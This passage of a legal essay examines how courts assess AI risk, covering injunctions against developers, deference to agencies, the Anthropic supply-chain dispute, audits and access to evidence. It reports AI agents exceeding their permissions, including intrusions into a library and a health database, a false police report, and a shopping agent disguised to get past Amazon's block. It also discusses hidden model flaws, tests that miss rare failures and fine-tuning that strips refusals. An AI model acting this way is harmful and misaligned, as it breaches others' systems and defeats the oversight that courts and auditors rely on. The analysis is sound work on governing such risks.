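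The nonprofits allege that the developers know of no reliable method to control their systems. If that is right, OpenAI could not meet the states' condition, and a conditional order would amount to a ban. The states could argue that a company unable to show its product is safe should not build it. But they would then have to justify a ban under the balance of hardship, instead of presenting the order as a safety standard that OpenAI could meet.

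### Evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened

The nonprofits rely heavily on the developers' statements. They cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's share-offering documents of 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance warning is more useful in court because it suggests that victims could not rely on being compensated. The lack of assured compensation is part of what makes harm irreparable, and it is also one of Shavell's reasons for acting before an accident.

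A court can usually admit a defendant's own statements as evidence against it, but Amodei's 25 per cent is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from observed failures. It also concerns the whole future of AI, whereas the judge needs to know how much an order against these five companies would reduce the danger. An injunction binds the parties and people acting with them, so other American companies and foreign developers could continue.

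Under Posner's formula, the result can depend on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the nonprofits have a 10 per cent chance of winning, a year's halt would cost the companies $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The right side of the formula is then 90 per cent of $50 billion, or $45 billion. The left side is larger only if the halt would prevent a catastrophe that had more than a 4.5 per cent chance of happening without it. The judge would therefore grant the halt if she accepted an expert's estimate of 10 per cent and refuse it if she accepted another's estimate of 1 per cent, and no experiment could show her which was right. Under *Winter*, the nonprofits would fail with either expert, because the test requires irreparable harm to be likely, however severe it would be.

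Past incidents give the judge firmer evidence. The nonprofits list an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The companies' logs could show what the agents did and how often. These incidents support an order against inadequate containment, but they are weaker evidence of a danger to all of humanity, which would require a much more capable system and a failure to stop it.

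### Who can sue

An attorney general can sue under a consumer-protection law without having lost anything, but since 2004 a private party using California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that the unfair practice caused it to lose money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' group could meet this requirement with staff time it had diverted to respond to an insurer's policy. A nonprofit challenging an AI deployment could point to staff it had moved from other work to deal with the system. Caring about the issue is not enough, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count because the work has to respond to the practice itself.

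Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. A group worried about the water agent would therefore have a better chance if it found a resident whose water supply depended on the agent, or if it sued in a state court.

Nonprofits also face a financial obstacle that the states do not. In California, a private applicant who wins an interim injunction must guarantee to pay the defendant's losses, up to an amount the judge sets, if the order turns out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. A guarantee large enough to cover the losses from a halt at five of the world's biggest AI developers could be far more than any nonprofit can afford. The groups could avoid it by waiting for a final injunction after trial, but the companies would keep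 building in the meantime.

### No defence that the AI acted on its own

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, when sued over harm by the system, that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has described the July intrusion as evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Under section 1714.46, a company cannot use that description to argue that its system acted autonomously.

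Under the section, a developer can still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. In the water case, the developer could not escape a claim by saying that the agent chose to restart the pump, but it could argue that the utility had given the agent the wrong password. California's complaint anticipates the foreseeability defence by calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that the test environment was flawed.

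Federal law against hacking may also apply. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that one provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already covers people who recklessly cause damage. But it applies only if someone intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. If an AI agent broke in and no employee meant it to, a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

### An order against an AI agent

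In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court restricted what an AI agent could do. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop. It alleged that Comet had disguised itself as ordinary Chrome and that, within a day of Amazon blocking it, Perplexity released an update that got past the block. Perplexity argued that customers may choose an agent to shop for them.

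Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet agent had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts and destroy the data it had collected. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

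The judge needed to know whether Amazon had refused permission and whether the agent had kept entering users' Amazon accounts anyway. She could determine both from letters and server records, without knowing how Comet's model worked or what values it had. Intent was simpler to establish than in the Hugging Face intrusion because Perplexity had built the agent to enter these accounts.

A utility that had not agreed to the water agent could make a similar case. It could send the agency a written refusal and then check its own records for the agent's address. If an engineer at the utility had lent the agent a password, the agency might claim permission. Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, the account holder's permission would not be enough if the system's owner had refused.

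### Federal law and state courts

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety when the states sued. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The 2026 suits also rest largely on consumer and nuisance law that long predates ChatGPT, so striking down a state's AI statute would leave most of their claims intact.

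Pre-emption is a more serious issue for Florida's request about children under 13. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act regulates companies that collect these children's data, and it overrides inconsistent state rules. A federal appeals court in California held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that claims under state law may go ahead if the state law forbids the same conduct as the federal Act, but Florida's courts do not have to follow that decision.

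In September, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court after considering its consumer-protection claims (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Such a ruling decides which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides particular claims.

Florida limited its requests about minors to Florida, but OpenAI cannot develop a model everywhere except Florida, so an order from a judge in Highlands County would in effect apply to the whole country. If judges in other states set different conditions, OpenAI would have to meet the strictest one, or would face conflicting orders that it could not all obey.

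### Whether legislatures should decide instead

A nationwide halt would affect jobs, medical research, defence and competition with China, and most of the people concerned would have no say in court. A legislature can hear from all of them, set one rule for every developer and change it later. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning when several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions under nuisance law. The Court held that Congress had given that task to the Environmental Protection Agency, which was better equipped for it.

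But Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act, and no comparable statute gives an agency authority over AI safety. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, because most of the 150 or more AI bills there had not had a committee vote. General laws against deception, negligence and nuisance exist partly to hold companies responsible for new products before a legislature passes specific rules for them.

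That reply is persuasive for false safety claims and badly secured tests, because judges have long dealt with misleading advertising and dangerous workplaces. It is much less persuasive for a ban on a whole class of models, because existing law requires judges to weigh harm against social value but sets no threshold for either.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state attorney general ask a judge for an injunction. It covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Amendments that August kept the power to seek an injunction but narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties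 before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, while smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

Under SB 1047, a judge could have checked the training costs, read the safety plan and watched a shutdown test. Deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would still have required a prediction, but the judge could have issued an order over a missing plan or a failed shutdown without one.

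## How closely courts examine technical judgements

In the suits against AI developers, the judge has to find the facts. When an agency has already studied a technology and decided that it is safe or dangerous, a court reviews the agency's findings instead. The standard of review is how closely the court examines someone else's decision. Under a strict standard, a judge might ask whether the water agent patches old pump controllers reliably. Under a lenient one, the judge would ask only whether the agency had a sensible reason to think so.

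### Bazelon against Leventhal

Two American judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, argued about this choice in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in petrol, and a maker of lead additives challenged the order. Scientists disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from exhaust fumes and how much harm it did. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order by five votes to four. Both judges voted for the agency but disagreed about how courts should treat such evidence.

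Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" could not reliably review scientific and mathematical evidence. He wanted them to ensure that the agency's procedure exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that the system of review assumes judges will "acquire whatever technical knowledge is necessary" to decide the legal questions. He did not want judges to set the lead limit themselves, but he thought a court that ignored the substance of the agency's decision would be failing to do its job.

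Suppose the water agency reports 200 successful trials on its replica network. Bazelon would ask whether the agency had published the results, let the utilities' engineers criticise them and answered the criticism. Leventhal would also ask what the agency can infer from 200 trials. If the agent damages a controller once in every 500 patches, 200 trials have about a 67 per cent chance of producing no damage. An expert can explain this to a judge in a few minutes.

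Both approaches can fail. The telephone records programme had detailed rules and regular reports to the court, but the description of the alert list was wrong for more than two years. Following procedure can also take a lot of time and work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision to the limit on fine particles in the air that changed one number and took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. But judges who try to follow the science may give up. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's discussion of a technical pollution case.

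### What the Supreme Court left for judges to check

The Supreme Court rejected much of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Bazelon had written a decision setting aside a nuclear waste rule because the agency's procedure was not thorough enough to examine the issues properly. The Court held that judges generally cannot demand more procedure than the law requires, though they could still ask whether the evidence supported the rule. A court therefore could not make the water agency let its engineers be cross-examined unless a statute, the agency's own rules or the Constitution required it.

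The nuclear waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court upheld this assumption because the Commission had discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. It added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Government lawyers can easily apply that phrase to AI, but an agency that hid its uncertainty would have a weaker claim to deference.

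Eighteen days later, the Supreme Court decided *State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it doubted that the seatbelts manufacturers planned to use would save many lives. It had never considered requiring airbags alone. All the justices found this failure arbitrary, a judgement that required no engineering expertise. Under *State Farm*, a court can set a decision aside if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. A resident could use the second ground if the water agency had never considered old pump controllers.

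In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but noted that judges must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. If Congress allowed only "reliable" AI agents into water networks, a court would now decide for itself what "reliable" meant and then defer to the agency on whether a particular agent qualified. These questions are hard to separate, because deciding whether an agent that fails on one patch in 100 is reliable involves both the meaning of the word and a judgement about engineering.

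In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on environmental reports, including on which effects to study and in how much detail. It reversed a D.C. Circuit decision that had faulted a report of more than 3,600 pages on a planned 88-mile railway in Utah for not studying enough of the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. Although the case concerned environmental reports, an agency could cite it to defend the scope of its AI tests. The water agency might argue that it was reasonable to leave old controllers out of its tests. A resident would cite *State Farm* in response, and the result could depend on whether the agency had explained the omission.

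Judges may also examine a decision more closely depending on whom it could harm. In a footnote to *Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that courts should normally trust legislatures on economic rules but examine laws against "discrete and insular minorities" more strictly, because such groups may be unable to protect themselves politically. Katyal argues for a similar approach to AI, because people missing from the training data resemble voters without political influence. This is a good reason to closely review a system that selects people for investigation. It applies less clearly to the water agent, unless the agency had tested it only on equipment in wealthy districts.

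### Systems already in use

Courts have also had to judge systems that were already affecting people, often without learning how they worked. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge had violated due process by using COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The developer, Northpointe, treated how COMPAS weighed its inputs as a trade secret. The court allowed the score because Loomis could check the information about him that it used, and because the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also ruled that a score could not determine a sentence, and it required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

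Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions, and the court was partly responsible for its own lack of understanding because it had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. The warnings the court ordered about possible errors in the scores are of limited use because they include no indication of how often scores are wrong.

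Secrecy had the opposite effect in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case about whether the district could dismiss teachers over scores they could not check. The software company SAS calculated the scores from pupils' test results and kept its code secret, even from the district. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores. The judge let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to find errors. But he rejected a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, because even a crude measure can pass that test. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

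The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine official records and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague considered whether the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt, so the judges could not determine whether the system learned from data, as its opponents suspected. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law violated the right to private life because nobody could check whether it struck a fair balance between that aim and privacy. In the Wisconsin case, missing information had instead hurt the challenger, Loomis, by leaving him without an argument.

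In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England considered a Cardiff resident's challenge to the use of live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential, so the judges could not tell whether the software misidentified women or ethnic minorities more often. They could still find that the police had breached equality law, which required the force to look into the question, because it had never done so itself or by "independent verification". The court also found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate.

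The police could correct these faults and start again. The National Physical Laboratory later ran the kind of test they had omitted, on a newer version of the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant racial difference at the recommended setting, but more false matches for Black people at a lower setting. A court trying to decide in 2020 whether the software was biased would have needed to specify a setting.

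In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse data automatically. Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had not yet started. The judges considered everything the laws would let police do with such software, and did not inspect the code. They found that both laws violated people's right to control their personal data, because they allowed very revealing analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. It also warned that self-learning systems need special safeguards, because officers may be unable to trace how such a system reached its result.

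A judge could review the water agent in the same way. If the law let the agency connect the agent to any controller for any purpose, the judge could see how broad the law was from its text, however well the agent had performed.

These decisions fit a wider pattern in the United States. Giulia Cusenza's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises 44 cases about government use of AI filed since 2010. The courts decided them almost entirely on procedural grounds, mainly due process. Cusenza derived six requirements from the rulings: notice with an explanation, a real chance to appeal, access to the relevant information, human oversight, public comment where the system amounts to a new rule, and assessment of the system, including periodic independent audits.

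Cusenza suggests that meeting these requirements would shield an agency from judicial review. Meeting them would probably help the agency win, but people could still sue. She also drew mainly on two databases of AI disputes, so her sample provides little evidence about systems that nobody challenged. A bigger difficulty for the water agent is that due process protects people about whom the government makes an individual decision, such as a teacher facing dismissal. The agency makes no decision about any particular household when it patches a pump, so residents may have no right to an explanation or an appeal. The agent could also damage pumps even if the agency met all six requirements.

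### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026, two federal courts considered whether an AI company might secretly turn its model against the government. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop either limit. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts six days later.

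In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures with an interim injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the evidence on each side.

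| What the government feared | Evidence for it | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables or alters Claude during an operation | The memorandum, which identified no technical means | Sworn statements that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model |
| Claude "drifts" as Anthropic adds data | The memorandum | A deployed model does not change, and a new version has to replace it completely |
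| A future version contains a hidden flaw | The general opacity of AI models | The department and cloud companies test each version before the department uses it |
| Anthropic interferes in operations | An offer to discuss exceptions by phone, and an executive's question about one operation | Its chief executive had told the department that he did not object to that operation |

In its final arguments, the government did not defend the first fear it had raised. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. Because the government had not challenged Anthropic's account, Lin could decide the technical question from the documents, without a trial. Her ruling does not prove that the department's tests would catch a hidden flaw, since a model can pass every test and still behave differently on an input that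 nobody tried. If the government had brought an expert to explain this, Lin would have had a technical dispute to resolve.

The government argued that it was predicting risk within its own expertise, so Lin's review had to be "most deferential", the phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. Lin answered that even maximum deference could not help the government when the department had no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. A company planning sabotage would also be unlikely to spend months openly arguing about its contract.

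Much of Lin's reasoning required no technical knowledge. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a statement, without explanation, that none were available. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. A response could have cleared up the department's misunderstanding about deployed models. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

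Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This worry is reasonable and could justify buying from another supplier, but it is much weaker evidence of sabotage, which the statute requires.

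The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. On that reading, the government no longer needed to show that there was a secret back door, because nobody disputed that Anthropic trains its own models.

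Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about altering deployed models in this case too. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It found "ample support" for the department's concern and accepted that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

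The two courts also described the technology differently. Lin treated the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit called the company "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company that cannot access a deployed model can still train the next one to refuse. Whether Anthropic had done so is a question of fact. One refusal that the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. A count of how often the military version had refused lawful tasks would have been more useful to both courts than an argument about what Anthropic might do.

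The stakes also influenced how far the judges would intervene. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted the financial risk to "a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In California, both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decision meanwhile leaves Anthropic excluded from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them, despite its victory before Lin.

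### Deferring to an audit

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes that courts reviewing such uses stop deferring to an agency's general expertise and defer to its audits instead. A judge would check whether the agency had evaluated its AI system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule being applied, the agency would have to go through a new public process.

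This proposal combines the two positions in *Ethyl*. The judge looks at procedure, as Bazelon wanted, but the procedure has to test whether the system works. Caputo expects it to cost less than today's layers of paperwork, because one evaluation can support thousands of decisions. The proposal concerns AI that agencies themselves use, so it fits the water agent better than the Anthropic dispute. But a similar rule would have quickly exposed that the department had no technical study to support what it said about back doors.

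An agency that audits itself has a reason to be lenient. A stricter rule would let courts defer only where an independent body had carried out a sound audit. The court would then have to decide whether the auditor was independent and whether the audit was sound, which would bring back some of the technical questions that deference was supposed to avoid.

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. Congress could set up a similar body to inspect AI auditors, but keeping it independent of the President would be difficult. Caputo recounts that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. A federal inspector who criticised the water agent could therefore lose their job. An inspector who answered to Congress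 or to the court would be safer from that pressure.

Someone also has to test whether the auditor can detect faults. An inspector could plant ten known faults in a copy of the water agent's set-up and see how many the auditor reports. If the auditor finds two, a judge should give little weight to its clean report on the real system. Finding nine would be more reassuring, but only about faults similar to the planted ones.

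The agency could also commission several audits and show the court only a favourable one. Suppose an unsafe AI agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one audit. If the agency commissions five audits and their errors are unrelated, the agent has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one. A judge who saw only the report from a passed audit would be badly misled. The rule would have to require agencies to disclose every audit they commission, including unfinished ones.

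In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that when experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the opposing experts more persuasive. If courts applied this rule to conflicting audits, an agency could choose the one it liked. A judge could do better by asking why the auditors disagree.

Suppose one auditor watches the water agent install 300 patches without a failure, and another counts nine failures in 300. If the first tested on modern controllers and the second on old ones, both may be right, and the judge could limit the approval to modern controllers. If they tested the same version on the same equipment, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in 200 times, and the judge could order a third test under conditions that both auditors accept. But the auditors might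 agree that the failure rate is 3 per cent and disagree about whether that is acceptable. Further testing can't settle that disagreement, so Congress or the agency would have to set the acceptable rate in advance and defend it publicly.

Some questions have no reliable audit yet, such as whether a model has a hidden tendency that appears only in rare situations. Caputo speculates that advances in reading a model's internal workings may eventually let courts check more of the substance. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer most where the science is least settled, but under the strict rule they would not defer at all on questions that nobody can yet audit. This change is sensible when an agency wants to deploy a system that could cause irreversible harm, because the agency chose to act before anyone could test the danger. It is harder to defend when an agency wants to stop such a system, because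 a regulator that blocked the water agent over an untestable risk would also lose deference. The rule should therefore treat permission and refusal differently.

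## Getting access, experts and protected information

An auditor or expert witness can examine only the material they are given access to. During discovery in an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, but the judge can refuse a request whose cost is out of proportion to its likely value. English judicial review relies more on a public body's duty to be candid with the court, and judges order disclosure of particular documents only when a fair decision requires it. The water agent's developer would probably resist disclosure in either country, because the material most useful for understanding the agent is also what a competitor or hacker would most want.

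### What a court can order a party to hand over

| Level of access | Question it can answer about the water agent | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as contracts and emails | What did the agency know when it approved the agent? | Lawyers' time, and the authors may have misunderstood the system |
| Outputs to inputs the examiner chooses | What does the agent do when it meets this controller? | Low, but the examiner may never try the input that causes a failure |
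| Logs | What did the agent do at this utility in March? | Exposure of passwords and other people's information |
| Test results | Which failures has the developer already seen? | Low, but the developer chose the tests |
| Code and settings | Which commands and permissions does the agent have? | Weeks of expert work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Weights | Is this the version the agency tested, and what happens inside it? | A thief could copy the whole model |
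| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring out a dangerous skill? | Specialists, computing power and a possibly dangerous new copy |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and an examiner who can fine-tune a copy can find out whether the model could still carry out those requests.

A judge should start with the disputed fact, because deeper access doesn't always give a better answer. If a town says the agent stopped its pump on 3 March, the log for that day is far more useful than the model's weights.

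Code can also take a long time to examine. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a man charged with murder in New Jersey asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to a DNA sample. The code had about 170,000 lines, and the developer estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeals court ordered access under conditions to protect the developer's secrets. An expert would normally search for the relevant parts instead of reading every line, but would need the whole program to find them.

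### The argument over black-box access

Black-box access lets an examiner give a system inputs and see its outputs, but not its inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this level of access. Black-box access exposes no code, and an auditor can repeat the same test after an update. The results also come from the system itself, whereas a design document describes what someone intended the system to do.

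Changing one input and comparing the results can be enough to prove a case without access to the code. American regulators accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using software that rejected older applicants. According to their complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview.

Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that an examiner who can only try inputs will miss rare failures. Suppose an AI agent sends a dangerous command in one of every 100,000 situations. An examiner who tries 10,000 random situations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. White-box access, the ability to inspect the code, weights and internal computation, lets the examiner calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards the dangerous command. Casper and colleagues also want auditors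 to have training records and the developer's internal test results.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, but they think an auditor often does not need access to the entire training process. For a complaint about one pump, black-box tests and logs are usually enough. The case for white-box access is much stronger if the agency wants approval to use the agent on hundreds of controllers, because a single rare failure could be disastrous.

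*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions. Where the people affected obtained at least partial access to evidence, they succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93 per cent). Without access, they succeeded in one of 11 (9 per cent). This is weak evidence that access itself wins cases, and Stewart warns that the pattern almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court. Stewart also coded the cases alone, and counted borderline claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which claimants with a strong case are more likely to be able to do. Another 17 cases without access were still pending, and if all of them succeeded, the success rate without access would rise to 64 per cent.

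### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over AI logs so far is in a New York copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

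OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even if that were right, up to 2,000 could be directly relevant. The judges also thought that conversations without copied text mattered, because OpenAI was claiming "fair use", a defence that depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers could not have checked what the search missed.

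The judges relied on three protections for users' privacy. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could read the sample. Removing identifying details is the least certain protection, since someone who describes their illness, job and town may be recognisable without a name. The users were not parties to the case and mostly could not object.

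A random sample would suit the water agent less well. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them change a controller, its 90-day log holds 900,000 actions, including 900 changes. A random 1 per cent sample would contain about nine changes. The judge should order production of all 900, plus a random sample of the other actions to check whether the agency has mislabelled any.

### Experts for the parties and for the court

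Most technical evidence comes from experts whom the parties choose and pay. This works best when both sides can afford an expert and both experts see the same material, because each then has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. Those conditions are hard to meet when one side has far fewer resources, such as a town of 3,000 people suing a national agency.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an independent expert. The expert must tell both sides about any findings, and either side can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets. Judges rarely use this power. A Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993 found that about four in five federal judges had never appointed such an expert.

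An appointed expert is most useful on a narrow question that could decide the case, such as whether the agent damages one make of controller. Broad questions take much longer. In the silicone breast implant litigation, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to assess whether the implants caused disease. They took about two years to report that they had found no convincing link. Most versions of the water agent would be replaced before a report that slow was finished.

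Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a special master, often a lawyer or retired judge, to do part of the court's work. A master could review thousands of log entries that the developer wants to keep secret and recommend which ones to release. The judge must decide the parties' objections afresh and generally cannot delegate the central question in the case. In 1997, the judge in an earlier case against Microsoft asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to propose findings on whether the company had violated a settlement. An appeals court ended the appointment because Microsoft had not consented and the judge had delegated the central question.

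Neither kind of appointment is designed for watching a company's software for years. For that, American courts have twice set up a technical committee.

### The Microsoft and Google committees

Microsoft had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system. It settled with the federal government and nine states in November 2001, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement a year later. The court's *Final Judgment* (2002) provided for a committee of three experts in software design. The governments chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could interview employees, copy documents, enter buildings, study the source code and hire staff. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and they could not work for either for two years afterwards.

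A separate group of states had refused to settle. According to eWeek, the judge rejected their request for a special master and told them to set up their own enforcement committee, which would have access to Microsoft's source code and accounts.

The three-member committee took some time to start. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, an archive of the proceedings, dates the nomination of the committee's last member, Edward Stritter, to 27 January 2003, eleven weeks after the judgment. The committee's most important work was checking technical documents that Microsoft had to supply so that other companies' servers could work with Windows. Its engineers tried to build software from the documents and found so many errors that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite much of the material. A judge who had only read the documents would probably have noticed few of these errors.

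The corrections took years. The court modified the judgment in 2006, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) proposed a further change. Supervision was due to last five years but ended in May 2011, after eight and a half.

Unusually, nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement hearing, and its members could not testify. Microsoft's engineers may have spoken to the committee more freely as a result, but the government would have needed other witnesses to prove any violation it found.

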